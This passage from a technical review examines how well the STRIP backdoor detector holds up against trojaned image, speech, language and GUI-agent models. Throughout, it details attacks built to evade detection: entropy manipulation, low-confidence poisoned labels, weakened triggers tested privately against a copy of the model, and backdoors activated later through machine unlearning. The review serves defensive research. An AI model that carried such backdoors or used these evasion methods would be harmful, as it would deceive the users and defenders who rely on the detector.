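It is also unclear how well the attack worked, because the reported figure is the model's overall accuracy rather than an attack success rate. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell from 81% to 73% when one of the ten classes carried the trigger, about what you would expect if the model got every image in that class wrong. On GTSRB, it fell from 94% to 75%. GTSRB has 43 classes, and one class could account for that drop only if it made up about a fifth of the test images.

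Their conclusion is still plausible without the evidence from the 20 images, because mixing in another picture changes almost every pixel by more than 1. That should destroy the hidden regularity and leave STRIP with, in effect, a blend of two clean images. The trigger's sensitivity to small pixel changes also limits the attack. Ma and colleagues note that standardising the pixel values, a common step before an image enters a network, can stop the trigger from working, and their workaround failed on simple datasets such as MNIST.

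## Backdoors trained to hide the entropy gap

Selective and image-specific triggers escape STRIP because blending disables them. An attacker who controls training can also manipulate the entropy score directly, by training the model to give predictions with as much entropy on blends of triggered images as on blends of clean ones. The trigger can still work on unblended images, and the system acts only on the model's predictions for those.

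### The STRIP team's own attack

Gao and colleagues call this entropy manipulation. They tested it on CIFAR10 with their eight-layer network and the large trigger, training the model to classify triggered images unpredictably whenever another image was mixed in. On unmixed images the trigger worked 99.95% of the time, compared with 100% for the ordinary backdoor. Clean and triggered images now had similar entropy distributions. If the distributions match exactly, a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images catches only 1% of triggered ones.

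However, the training also changed the scores of clean images, which were now always above 3.0 bits, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32. With the ordinary backdoor, they had averaged 1.11. An output with 3.0 bits of entropy can't give any class a probability above about 35%, so the model was close to guessing on blends of clean images. The scores also no longer followed a normal distribution, and the same thing happened on GTSRB.

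The likely reason is that the model learned a broader rule than the attacker needed. Training taught it to give uncertain predictions on blends containing the trigger, and it apparently extended this to all blends.

A defender can therefore notice the manipulation while setting the threshold, using only clean images, so STRIP can test the model as well as its inputs. It can also reveal tampering with a model already in service. With a threshold of 0.38 bits and clean scores above 3.0, false alarms would stop, and a defender who expects about 100 of them in 10,000 clean inputs should suspect a problem.

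High entropy on clean blends doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. *Like Oil and Water* found that training for group robustness can also leave a model unsure about every kind of blend. Buyers usually don't know what a version of the model without a backdoor would score. The average clean score in Gao and colleagues' ordinary experiments ranged from 0.19 to 1.11 bits, so a model that scores above 3.0 clearly stands out, but one that scores 1.5 might not.

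### Keeping the clean scores normal

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* removes this warning sign. Its attacker breaks into the computer running the model and overwrites some of the weights in memory. The researchers rejected Gao and colleagues' version of entropy manipulation because of the abnormal clean scores, and instead kept the average and spread of the scores close to their values before the tampering.

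They tested this on an MNIST classifier with a four-pixel trigger that makes the model answer 5. Without the constraint, the scores of triggered digits clustered near zero, the pattern STRIP uses to detect them. With it, the scores of clean and triggered digits had nearly the same distribution as before the attack. The table compares the downsides of hiding the entropy gap in the two studies.

| Study and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary backdoor | Clean accuracy, hidden backdoor | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, hidden |
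|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, CIFAR10 | 87.34% | 86.61% | 100% | 99.95% |
| *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, MNIST | 99.12% | 97.36% | 99.97% | 95.16% |

The constraint raised the trigger's failure rate from 0.03% to 4.84%, or about one attempt in 21. This would matter little to an attacker who can try twice, since two independent attempts would both fail only 0.23% of the time. The hidden backdoor easily meets the paper's standard for an effective attack, which requires that the trigger work more than 90% of the time and that clean accuracy fall by no more than five percentage points.

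The loss of clean accuracy is more of a problem for the attacker. The untampered model classified 99.24% of digits correctly, so the attack raised the error rate from 0.76% to 2.64%. On 1,000 labelled digits, the user would expect about 26 errors instead of eight. In this scenario the user knows the untampered model's accuracy, so repeating the accuracy test should reveal the change. They could also compare the weights in memory with the original file, which would expose the tampering without any images.

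Someone who receives a backdoored model from a provider has neither point of comparison. They might still be suspicious of 97.36% accuracy on MNIST, where even small networks reach 99%. On a harder task, they would have little reason to question a model that is two points less accurate than a clean one. The provider also wouldn't have to match a clean model's entropy scores exactly, because any distribution in the usual range would pass.

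Other measurements on the blends might still reveal the backdoor. The attack controls the entropy of individual outputs but not whether they agree with one another, so counting the predicted classes might separate clean from triggered digits even when H doesn't. The paper doesn't report how often the predictions on triggered blends agreed, so it is unclear whether this check would have worked. An attacker who expected it could try to hide the agreement as well, perhaps with a further loss of accuracy.

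How much an attacker must give up to hide the gap is also uncertain, since the evidence comes from one model on one easy dataset. Clean digits tend to have entropy close to zero anyway, so the attacker had only a small gap to close. On CIFAR10, where clean images averaged about 1 bit, the attacker might have to give up more. However, to keep the tampering inconspicuous, this attacker could change at most 1,000 weights in each of four layers, out of 3.3 million in total. A provider who trains the whole model has more freedom and might give up less.

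### Backdoors with low confidence

Because H measures confidence, a trigger can also escape STRIP if it makes the model predict the target class without high confidence. Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020) built such an attack in *HaS-Nets*. (Surya Nepal also co-authored the STRIP paper.) Their attacker controls less than 2% of the training data and doesn't know the network or the defence. The labels on the poisoned examples give the target class only moderate probability and spread the rest over the other classes.

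To see how strongly this affects the score, suppose there are ten classes, and the model gives the target class a fixed probability on every blend and divides the rest equally among the other nine.

| Probability of the target class | Entropy score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.79 |
| 70% | 1.83 |
| 40% | 2.87 |

In Gao and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, the thresholds for a 1% false rejection rate (FRR) were 0.28 and 0.38 bits. Even a model that gives the target class 90% probability on every blend would escape detection.

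Ali and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR10 with the STRIP team's released code and the same network. The attack success rate stayed above 90% as long as the labels gave the target class a probability above 30%. At 20% the trigger often failed, probably because the training signal was too weak for the model to learn it. With low-confidence labels, STRIP's false acceptance rate (FAR) was high, and the attack's success rate against STRIP was 99%, according to the abstract. Raising the threshold caught more attacks but also rejected more clean images.

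A backdoor can reliably make a model predict the target label without high confidence. Gao and colleagues' principle that strong attacks are easy to detect depends on reliability and high confidence occurring together, as they did with the triggers they tested.

But low confidence has drawbacks for the attacker. A door lock or payment system may act only on predictions above, say, 90% confidence, so it would reject a triggered input that gets 40%. The defender can also check the model's confidence on the unmixed image, which STRIP ignores. If the attacker lowers confidence too far, triggered inputs may have much higher entropy than clean ones. STRIP's single lower threshold would let them through, but BackdoorBench's implementation, which also has an upper threshold, might flag them. An attacker who knows roughly what entropy clean images produce could avoid this by aiming for the middle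 of that range.

The attack as tested also requires a training pipeline that accepts probabilities as labels. A provider who trains the model can use such labels, but an attacker who only contributes images usually can't, because people who collect images from strangers tend to ask for one class name per image.

### Backdoors that often fail

A backdoor can also be weak in the sense that its trigger often fails. Failed triggers then inflate the FAR, as with the weak noise trigger for speech.

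*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how widely success rates can vary. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a tiny artificial one, for instance the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10 into 100. The attacker offers this as a service and hides a trigger in the compressed images, but cannot influence how the customer trains a model on them. A simple version of the attack, with a fixed white square, succeeded on 69.2% of CIFAR10 images with one network and 10.5% with another. A trigger with no effect would score about 10%, because the test included images that already belonged to the target class. Adjusting the trigger during compression raised the success rates to 99.9% and 100%.

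The trigger works on 69.2% of inputs, so a detector could stop every successful attack and still have an FAR of about 30% if it accepted the inputs on which the trigger failed. A high FAR therefore doesn't show that the attacker gave up attack success to avoid detection.

Liu and colleagues say that their attacks can get around nine defences. But the attack can fail if the customer uses a different network from the one the attacker planned for. With one compression method, the stronger version worked on 99.9% of CIFAR10 images with the planned network, but on only 47% with another. A backdoor may therefore be weak because of how the attacker has to deliver it, even if the attacker would have preferred a strong one.

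In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, published in August 2026, the attacker deliberately lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by training an ordinary backdoored model further until the trigger works only occasionally. The trigger and target class stay the same, and accuracy on clean images hardly changes. STRIP detected the ordinary backdoors, with both a patch and a blended pattern as the trigger, but missed the weakened ones, whose entropy scores overlapped heavily with those of clean images. Neural Cleanse and two other methods that inspect the model also missed them.

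The researchers attribute STRIP's failure to how little disturbance the weakened triggers tolerate. In their measurements, these triggers soon stopped working as the disturbance grew, so few should still work after the input is blended with a whole second image.

The STRIP result is less decisive than it looks, because the paper gives neither the success rate of the backdoors in this test nor a separate result for the triggered images that did fool the model. If the trigger worked on only 5% of images, the other 95% would be harmless and should score like clean ones. The two distributions would then overlap almost completely even if STRIP caught every working attack. The survival measurements make it unlikely that STRIP would catch them all, since a trigger that barely works on plain images will probably fail on most blends. But the few images on which the trigger works best might also be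 the ones on which it best survives blending.

### When a low success rate is enough

An attacker who can choose the input and needs only one success has little need for a high success rate. *Low-ASR Backdoors* assumes that the attacker keeps a copy of the model and tests candidate images on it privately. If the trigger works on 5% of images and the outcomes are independent, testing 59 candidates gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If it works on 1%, the same chance requires 299 candidates. The attacker then submits a single image that worked, so the system's owner never sees the failures.

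The attacker can also run STRIP on the copy, using their own clean images to estimate the threshold, and discard candidates that work but have suspiciously low entropy. The attacker can't know which overlays the defender will draw, but with 100 blends per input the score should not vary much, so a candidate that scores well above the threshold would probably pass.

Gao and colleagues' suggestion that some attackers would do better with an adversarial example applies here too. *Low-ASR Backdoors* tests how much the weakened backdoor still adds. On a model without a backdoor, pushing a clean image into the target class took about 30 small computed adjustments. On a model with a weakened backdoor, a triggered image that had failed on its own needed about two. A modern computer can easily make 30 adjustments, so the saving is minor. The difference in durability may matter more, since reducing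 the number of colour levels and blurring the image undid 80% of the ordinary adversarial examples but almost none of the backdoor inputs.

Private testing helps an attacker only if the deployed model receives the same input that the attacker tested. This is possible with uploaded files, such as documents, profile pictures or malware. Private testing helps much less when the input comes from a camera, because a fragile trigger may stop working when the camera captures it. Someone who wants to get through a face-recognition door at a particular moment needs a trigger that nearly always works, and being turned away 19 times out of 20 would attract attention even if STRIP flagged nothing.

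A low attack success rate can still be enough in the physical world if the attacker doesn't care who is harmed. For example, a sticker that makes one in 20 passing cars misread a stop sign would be dangerous at a busy junction. A car that combines many video frames would be safer if the errors in different frames are largely independent.

### Does evasion cost the attacker the attack?

Discussing their test with transparent triggers, Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker who makes detection less likely also makes the attack less successful. But at 90% transparency, the success rate fell only from 100% to 99.93%, and the share of triggered images that STRIP missed rose only from zero to 0.10%. These changes are too small to establish a general rule. The missed images that they inspected by hand support the argument better, since the trigger had stopped working on most of them. However,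 those images came from an ordinary backdoor that was not designed to avoid STRIP.

Attackers who did try to hide the entropy gap sacrificed much less than the argument implies. Entropy manipulation lowered attack success by 0.05 percentage points on CIFAR10, and the version that also keeps clean scores normal lowered it by 4.8 points on MNIST. BELT, which makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, involved practically no loss. For text, an ordinary backdoor with a two-word trigger achieves much the same result.

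Evading STRIP often weakens the attack in ways that the success rate doesn't measure. The model may be less accurate on clean inputs, which a careful buyer might notice, or less confident, which matters if the system acts only on sure predictions. With BELT and the weakened backdoors, the trigger tolerates less disturbance. Gao and colleagues are therefore right that evasion has drawbacks for the attacker, and in physical settings they may be serious. But a provider who trains the model, knows about STRIP and can submit exact files is well placed to accept them.

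### Backdoors that are switched on later

*ReVeil* (2025) describes an attack that conceals a backdoor by weakening it, then restores it through machine unlearning. Unlearning removes the influence of selected training examples from a finished model, for instance because the person who supplied them has withdrawn consent. The attacker contributes some data that implant the backdoor and other data that suppress it, and later asks the model's owner to unlearn the suppressing data.

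Before the unlearning, the trigger rarely works, so tests on triggered inputs find little to detect. A defender who examines the model only once, before deployment, will therefore miss the backdoor. A detector that checks every input is less affected. Once the backdoor is active, the trigger has to override the rest of the image, and if it does so as firmly as an ordinary trigger, STRIP should be able to detect it. The defender would have to set a new threshold after the unlearning, as after any other change to the model.

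## Independent comparisons on classifiers

Most of the STRIP failures described so far were reported by people who had designed attacks meant to escape detection. Other researchers have compared STRIP with their own detectors, usually on backdoors not built to avoid it. They also have a reason to want STRIP to do badly, but their tests show how it performs when other people run it on other networks.

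### The same triggers on other networks

Liu, Khreishah and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks (TROJDEF)*, compared STRIP with TrojDef, a detector that works in a similar way. TrojDef also perturbs each input many times, but it adds random noise instead of other images and counts predicted classes instead of measuring confidence. Let p₁ be the share of noisy copies that get the most common prediction and p₂ the share that get the second most common. The score is

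L = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · [(p₁ − p₂) · σ − β]))

where σ is the strength of the noise and α and β are constants. A high score means that the noise hardly changes the prediction, so the input is suspicious. Because TrojDef uses only labels, it would also work on a service that doesn't return probabilities.

Liu and colleagues tested both detectors on networks supplied by the STRIP team and on networks they trained themselves, with six convolutional layers for CIFAR10 and 20 for GTSRB. They also used ResNet-50, a large network that a third party had trained on ImageNet, and retrained it on poisoned data. Many people build classifiers by retraining a pretrained network. The table gives STRIP's false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of triggered images missed, at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%. Trigger names in quotation marks are Liu and colleagues' labels, and CUB-200 is a set of bird photographs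 in 200 classes.

| Dataset and trigger | STRIP team's network | Liu and colleagues' own network | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, "face" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CIFAR10, "watermark" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR10, "bottle" | not tested | 1.10% | 24.50% |
| CIFAR10, "star" | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, "face" | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, "watermark" | not tested | 100% | 100% |
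| GTSRB, "bottle" | not tested | 100% | 0% |
| GTSRB, "star" | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| CUB-200, "face" | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| CUB-200, "watermark" | not tested | not tested | 3.59% |

The triggers worked on at least 98% of images in every case but one, the bottle trigger on CIFAR10 with ResNet-50, where the rate was 89.48%. TrojDef missed 19.5% of the triggered images in that case and at most 1.15% in each of the others.

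Liu and colleagues write that some of STRIP's FARs rose from 0% to 100% when they replaced the STRIP team's network with their own, but the results support this only in part. With their own networks, the FAR was 100% only on GTSRB, where they had no result from the STRIP team's network for comparison. On CIFAR10, the FAR stayed at 0% for both triggers that they tested on the two networks. The FAR rose from 0% to 100% on the same dataset only for the face trigger on ResNet-50, but STRIP caught every image with the watermark on that type of network.

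They also state incorrectly that Gao and colleagues had not tested STRIP on GTSRB. Gao and colleagues did test it there and missed no triggered signs. Tang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival detector, caught 95% of triggered signs with STRIP at an FRR of 1.82%. STRIP can clearly work on traffic signs, so its complete failure on four triggers in a row needs an explanation.

### Miss rates of exactly 100%

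In nine cases the FAR was 100%, meaning STRIP flagged no triggered images. According to Liu and colleagues, a network with a different architecture may learn different features for the clean classes and become more sensitive to perturbation, so that clean and triggered images get similar entropy scores. But if the scores were indistinguishable, the FAR would be about 99%, because a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images would also catch about 1% of triggered ones.

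The FAR also fell from 100% to 0% when they raised the FRR slightly. This happened between FRRs of 0.75% and 1% for the star on their own CIFAR10 network, and between 0.25% and 0.5% for the watermark.

This pattern would arise if the threshold came from a fitted normal curve, as in Gao and colleagues' 2019 paper, because such a threshold can turn negative, and STRIP then flags nothing. For example, if the mean clean score is 2.4 standard deviations above zero, the threshold is positive at an FRR of 1% and negative at 0.75%. At an FRR of 1%, the threshold turns negative when the mean is less than 2.33 standard deviations above zero. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the mean was only 2.6 to 3.6 standard deviations above zero, so a model wouldn't have to be very unusual to fall below 2.33.

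Liu and colleagues describe STRIP's threshold only as a percentile of the clean scores. They fitted a curve to the clean scores for TrojDef and may have done the same for STRIP. If they had instead taken the threshold from the sorted scores, the jump for the star would require nearly all the triggered images to score between the 0.75th and 1st percentiles of the clean scores, which is much less likely.

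If the fitted curve is the cause, the threshold is at fault, not the entropy score. A defender would notice a negative threshold before using the system and could set it from the sorted scores instead. This would probably have made STRIP work on CIFAR10, since the triggered scores must have been low for the FAR to drop to zero. The effect on GTSRB is less clear, because the FAR stayed at 100% at every FRR tried on the team's own network.

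### Retraining the same network

A less dramatic experiment by Liu and colleagues raises more concern about STRIP. They kept the STRIP team's MNIST architecture and the heart-shaped trigger, and varied only the training settings, including the batch size (the number of images the network processes between weight updates) and the learning rate (which controls how large those updates are).

| Change from the standard setting | Attack success rate | STRIP's FAR |
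|---|---|---|
| None (20 passes through the data, learning rate 0.001, batch size 128) | 100% | 17.05% |
| 12 passes | 99.54% | 0.3% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 99.54% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.003 | 99.93% | 1.05% |
| Batch size 64 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Batch size 200 | 100% | 8.40% |

STRIP missed between one in 1,000 and one in five triggered digits across the six models, even though the attacker did nothing to hide the trigger. A threshold below zero can't explain these figures, because STRIP caught most of the images. All six models classified about 99% of clean digits correctly, so a user would have no reason to prefer one.

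The results show that a single backdoored model is a poor basis for a claim about STRIP's error rate. Clean MNIST digits have entropies so close to zero that a small change in the model's confidence can move many triggered digits across the threshold. Liu and colleagues measured an FAR of only 0.1% for the same trigger on the network that the STRIP team had supplied, so that network was favourable to STRIP. The results don't show which settings are good for STRIP, because they come from one model per setting and a second run with the same settings might have differed as much.

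### Eight attacks in TrojanZoo

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had no detector of their own in the comparison they report in *TrojanZoo*. They used their toolkit of the same name to test STRIP against eight attacks, with ten backdoored models per attack and 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per model. They aimed for an FRR of 5%, averaged the two images in each blend and used 64 blends per input.

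| Attack | How it works | Triggered inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | A fixed patch | 7% |
| TrojanNN | A patch with a pattern designed to excite chosen neurons | 13% |
| Reflection-Backdoor | A reflection of another picture | 34% |
| Targeted-Backdoor | A trigger at a random position | 27% |
| Latent Backdoor | Training makes triggered inputs resemble the target class inside the network | 91% |
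| Embarrassingly-Simple-Backdoor | An added module recognises the trigger and overwrites the prediction | 10% |
| Adversarial-Backdoor-Embedding | Training makes triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network | 7% |
| Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC) | The attacker optimises the trigger and the model together | 99% |

The result for BadNet is the most surprising, because a fixed patch is the type of trigger that Gao and colleagues detected almost without error. It is even worse than it looks. Pang and colleagues also report the precision, the share of flagged inputs that carried the trigger, which was 41% for BadNet. With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, this means that STRIP flagged about 10% of the clean ones:

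0.07 / (0.07 + 0.10) ≈ 0.41

Their figures for the other attacks also imply an FRR of about 10%, twice the intended rate. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores, with 5% of clean inputs beyond each threshold, would produce this rate, though they don't describe doing this. Either way, STRIP flagged a smaller share of BadNet's triggered inputs than of clean ones.

A faulty program probably isn't the whole reason, since the same program detected 99% of IMC's triggered inputs. Pang and colleagues conclude that the triggers of IMC and Latent Backdoor dominate the blends. Averaging halves the strength of a trigger, which weakens these two attacks least. When the researchers trained backdoors with triggers that were 80% transparent, IMC and Latent Backdoor still succeeded on 100% of CIFAR10 images, but BadNet succeeded on only 72.4%.

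This fits the idea that STRIP detects triggers that keep working when the input is disturbed. BadNet's patch worked on more than 90% of unblended images, but evidently on too few of the blended ones for STRIP to detect it reliably. An attacker can also remove this robustness from an attack that STRIP detects well. Pang and colleagues retrained IMC models on correctly labeled images with faint copies of the trigger, so that only a strong trigger would work. For a 6×6-pixel trigger, this cut STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points.

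(They also timed STRIP, at 0.18 seconds per input on a Quadro RTX 6000 graphics processor. NEO, a detector that covers parts of the image to see whether the prediction changes, took 7.7 seconds.)

### From patches to patterns and filters

Two later comparisons vary the type of trigger more systematically. *NCCR* proposes a detector that measures how much the outputs of individual neurons change when strong noise destroys the image. It also tests STRIP and activation clustering, which likewise uses neuron outputs, on backdoored ResNet-34 networks. The table gives STRIP's F1 score for each trigger.

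| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small opaque patch | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Blended | A semi-transparent pattern over the image | 0.742 | 0.706 |
| SIG | Faint, regular stripes across the image | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| ReFool | What looks like a reflection in glass | 0.685 | 0.649 |

The other two detectors scored at least 0.98 in every test. F1 combines the precision P with the recall R, the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags:

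F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half the inputs carry the trigger, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.667. STRIP scored lower than that on SIG with both datasets and on ReFool with GTSRB, but the F1 score alone doesn't show that it was useless. With the same split of inputs, an F1 score of 0.645 could mean that STRIP caught 48% of attacks at an FRR of 1%, which would be quite useful, or 71% at an FRR of 50%, which would not. *NCCR* doesn't give the threshold or the FRR, so a reader can't tell which it was. It is also an unfinished preprint, and the to-do list at the end includes more detailed results.

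*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) gives both rates. Its method checks a model before deployment by searching for a pattern that sends most images to one class. The paper compares this method with STRIP and several other defences, first on triggers that work on every class. In each cell, the first number is the share of triggered cases that STRIP caught, and the second is the share of clean cases it wrongly flagged.

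| Dataset and network | Patch | Blended pattern | Image filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, VGG-16 | 89% / 4% | 92% / 4% | 10% / 3% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 97% / 1% | 57% / 5% | 34% / 5% |
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | 44% / 5% | 53% / 5% | 14% / 5% |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | 83% / 5% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |

STRIP usually did well on patch triggers and always did badly on filter triggers, which change the look of the whole image. On blended patterns, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 92%. With source-specific triggers, which work only on inputs from one class, STRIP did no better than chance, flagging an average of 4% of triggered inputs and just under 4% of clean ones across the same 12 combinations. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that STRIP fails when a trigger has a single source class.

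Popovic and colleagues also tested a natural trigger, a feature that already occurs in some pictures of a class, such as a green meadow behind a ram. STRIP caught 8% of inputs with this trigger and wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs. Pictures of rams without a meadow keep their correct label, so this trigger, too, depends on the rest of the image.

Popovic and colleagues took most of the numbers for the 24 combinations of network and trigger from an earlier paper on FreeEagle, a method for inspecting models. The comparison is therefore not a new test from 2025, and anyone who counts both papers would count the same experiments twice. STRIP judges inputs while the other methods in the comparison judge whole models, and it is unclear which the rates refer to.

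The original experiments used only small images, and the ImageNet-R results help to fill that gap. On ImageNet-R, which in this study is a set of 20 ImageNet classes, STRIP caught just 44% of the patches. In Liu and colleagues' tests on bird photographs of about 300 by 500 pixels, it missed 3.59% of images with one trigger and all of those with the other. STRIP can evidently work on large images, but it has been less reliable on them than on CIFAR10.

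### Results by type of trigger

The table combines results from this and earlier sections, including tests on speech and text. "Caught" means the share of triggered inputs or cases that STRIP flagged. For text, the result also depends on the share of words researchers replace, which has ranged from 5% to 70%, so a poor result at one setting is weak evidence of how STRIP performs at another.

| Type of trigger | STRIP's result | Source |
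|---|---|---|
| Patch or other fixed, visible pattern | F1 0.98 to 0.99 | *NCCR* |
| | 44% to 97% caught | Popovic and colleagues |
| | 7% caught (BadNet) | Pang and colleagues |
| | 0% to 100% caught, depending on the model | Liu and colleagues |
| Trigger optimised together with the model | 99% caught | Pang and colleagues |
| Semi-transparent pattern | F1 0.71 to 0.74 | *NCCR* |
| | 0% to 92% caught | Popovic and colleagues |
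| Faint stripes | F1 0.63 to 0.65 | *NCCR* |
| Reflection | F1 0.65 to 0.68 | *NCCR* |
| | 34% caught | Pang and colleagues |
| Image filter | 0% to 34% caught | Popovic and colleagues |
| Slight warping of the image | 13.3% caught, 29.9% of clean inputs flagged | *RPP* |
| Separate noise pattern for each image | 48.6% caught, 19.7% of clean inputs flagged | *RPP* |
| Source-specific patch, pattern or filter | 0% to 11% caught | Popovic and colleagues |
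| Sound added to speech | AUROC 99.97% to 100% | *STEP* |
| Room acoustics or emotion in speech | AUROC 76.2% to 76.6% | *STEP* |
| Sentence structure in text | At most half caught | *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* |

STRIP works best when the trigger is a distinct object or sound that the attacker adds to the input, and less well when the trigger is spread thinly over the input or transforms all of it. Several research groups found this contrast with different networks and data, so it is probably real. But the results for patch triggers range from excellent to worse than chance.

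### Why the numbers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from studies using different measures. In the earlier example, where clean and triggered scores visibly overlap, one researcher could report an AUROC of 92% and another an FAR of 84% at an FRR of 1% for the same detector on the same inputs. The F1 score would be 0.28 at that FRR, 0.66 at an FRR of 5%, and 0.85 at the threshold that maximizes it.

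Triggers that don't work also affect the results. Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet but retrained it only briefly, so the face trigger worked on 27.67% of images and the watermark on 42.75%. STRIP's FARs were 80.15% and 80.95%. Even if STRIP let through every image on which the face failed, those images would account for only 72.33 of the 80.15 percentage points. The other 7.82 points must be successful attacks, so STRIP missed at least 28% of the attacks that worked. The same calculation gives at least 55% for the watermark. Both figures are bad for a detector. The two FARs are similar, but these lower bounds suggest that the triggers may not be equally hard to catch.

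The blending weights probably matter more than the number of blends. Using 64 blends instead of 100 makes each score only slightly noisier, whereas the weights determine how strongly the trigger appears in the blended image. Gao and colleagues' released code adds the two images with a weight of 1 each, while Pang and colleagues averaged them. This difference could explain much of the gap between their results for small patches, although nobody seems to have tested both settings on the same models.

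Finally, the models differ, and the MNIST experiment shows that this alone can change the FAR from 0.1% to 20%. Pang and colleagues averaged over ten models for each attack, so their results depend less on any one training run than results from a single model do.

### STRIP as an untuned baseline

Researchers who propose a detector know its settings well but usually run older methods without tuning them. Le and colleagues, for instance, used default settings for the methods they compared with *TED++*. Liu and colleagues argue that STRIP is hard or even impossible to tune because there is no clear guidance on which held-out images to use as overlays. But a defender can also vary how strongly the overlay covers the input, much as TrojDef varies the strength of its noise.

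TrojDef, Liu and colleagues' own detector, shows how much such choices matter. It adds noise to a patch of random size at a random position, only in the blue colour channel, and adjusts the strength to the brightness of the image. Without the random patches and the adjusted strength, it missed every triggered image in all 21 combinations of dataset, trigger and network when the noise was in the blue channel, and in 20 of the 21 when the noise was in all three channels. The same paper tested STRIP without any comparable adjustments.

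These papers are therefore weak evidence of how well STRIP could perform if tuned, but better evidence of how it performs with its default settings. Many defenders would use those defaults, since they have no triggered inputs on which to test other settings. Comparisons within a paper are also more reliable than comparisons between papers. In *NCCR*, for example, STRIP's high score for patches makes a gross error in its code unlikely, so its much lower score for stripes probably reflects the trigger.

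Some methods that score higher than STRIP aren't suitable replacements for it. *NCCR*'s detector and activation clustering need the outputs of neurons inside the model, which a defender who can only query the model can't see. DeBackdoor needs only queries, but it tests the model before deployment and can't pick out triggered inputs afterward. TrojDef is the closest substitute, but when the trigger was the Hello Kitty picture at 90% transparency, it missed 91.4% of triggered images on one CIFAR10 network and 95.75% on another. The trigger failed on about a third of the images, so at least 60% of all triggered images both fooled the model and got past the detector.

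## Tests on segmentation, speech recognition, language models and GUI agents

STRIP's score is the average entropy of a model's predictions, each of which is one set of class probabilities. Many models produce something else, such as a label for every pixel, a sentence or an action on a screen. To run STRIP on such a model, researchers have to decide which part of the output to score and how to perturb the input. If STRIP then performs poorly, the researchers may have adapted it badly, or the backdoor may lack the property STRIP relies on, which is a trigger that overrides whatever surrounds it.

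The table lists the choices made in three of these tests. A GUI agent is a model that operates a graphical user interface, and tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| Type of model | What replaces the blend | What replaces the class entropy | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | Noise added to the image | Entropy at each pixel, combined into one score | Designers of an attack |
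| Language model | Another text of about 60 tokens added to the input | Entropy of the first generated token | Designers of an attack |
| GUI agent | The screenshot averaged with another screenshot | Entropy over the types of action | Designers of a rival detector |

### A label for every pixel

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to each pixel of an image. A backdoor can make it label a car as road, which would remove the car from a self-driving system's map of the scene. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, tested STRIP on nine backdoor attacks against segmentation models, six of their own and three from earlier papers. In their car-to-road attack, the trigger is a semi-transparent circle on the car, an eighth as wide as the car. With the trigger present, the model labelled 94.3% of the car pixels as road.

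They computed the entropy at each pixel, combined the values into one score per image, and compared 250 clean with 250 triggered images. The two sets of scores had nearly the same distribution. STRIP caught between 1.7% and 10.7% of the triggered images, depending on the attack. One of the nine attacks is a weak test of STRIP, because its trigger changed only 18% of the pixels it was meant to change. The other eight had success rates of 79% to 98%.

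Zhang and colleagues also report areas under the curve of 43% to 52%, but these don't seem to be AUROCs in the usual sense. Another detector's value in the same study changes with the threshold, and an AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. STRIP's values fit a simpler calculation, the average of the share of triggered images flagged and the share of clean images accepted. If they were calculated this way, STRIP flagged 10.7% of the triggered images in the car-to-person attack and about 25% of the clean ones. The overlapping distributions are therefore better evidence of STRIP's failure than these values are.

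Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the attack affecting only a small part of the image. Suppose a car fills 5% of the picture and the trigger lowers the entropy of its pixels from 1 bit to 0. If the image score is an average, it falls by only 0.05 bits, which ordinary differences between street scenes could hide. This is a weakness of the adaptation, since a defender could look at the map of entropies before combining them. But it isn't obvious what they should look for, because a clean model's predictions also have low entropy over large parts of a street scene, such as the sky.

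The perturbation may also have weakened the test. Zhang and colleagues describe it as noise, which makes a picture harder to read but adds no competing objects, so it doesn't test whether the trigger can override the content of a second image. Overlaying real images might not have helped much, though. Street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and sky at the top, so two of them would have the same class at many pixels, and blending them would do little to raise the entropy of the model's predictions.

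However well it is adapted, STRIP could also miss a backdoor that turns cars into road. The backdoor needs a car to work on, so blending a second scene over the car can disrupt it, as it can a source-specific trigger. One of the nine attacks affects only red cars, so an overlay could stop it just by changing the car's colour.

### A single word in a transcript

In most earlier attacks on speech recognisers, a trigger sound makes the model write a fixed sentence whatever the speaker says. STRIP's principle carries over fairly directly to these attacks, because a dominant trigger should produce the same sentence with high confidence on every blend.

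Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026), in *GhostWord*, describe an attack that changes one word of a transcript and leaves the rest as it was. The attacker lays about 0.4 seconds of faint noise over a spoken word, and the model writes a different word, for example "allowed" instead of "denied". The attacker can plant several noises in one model, each with its own target word. Across four models and two languages, the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time on average.

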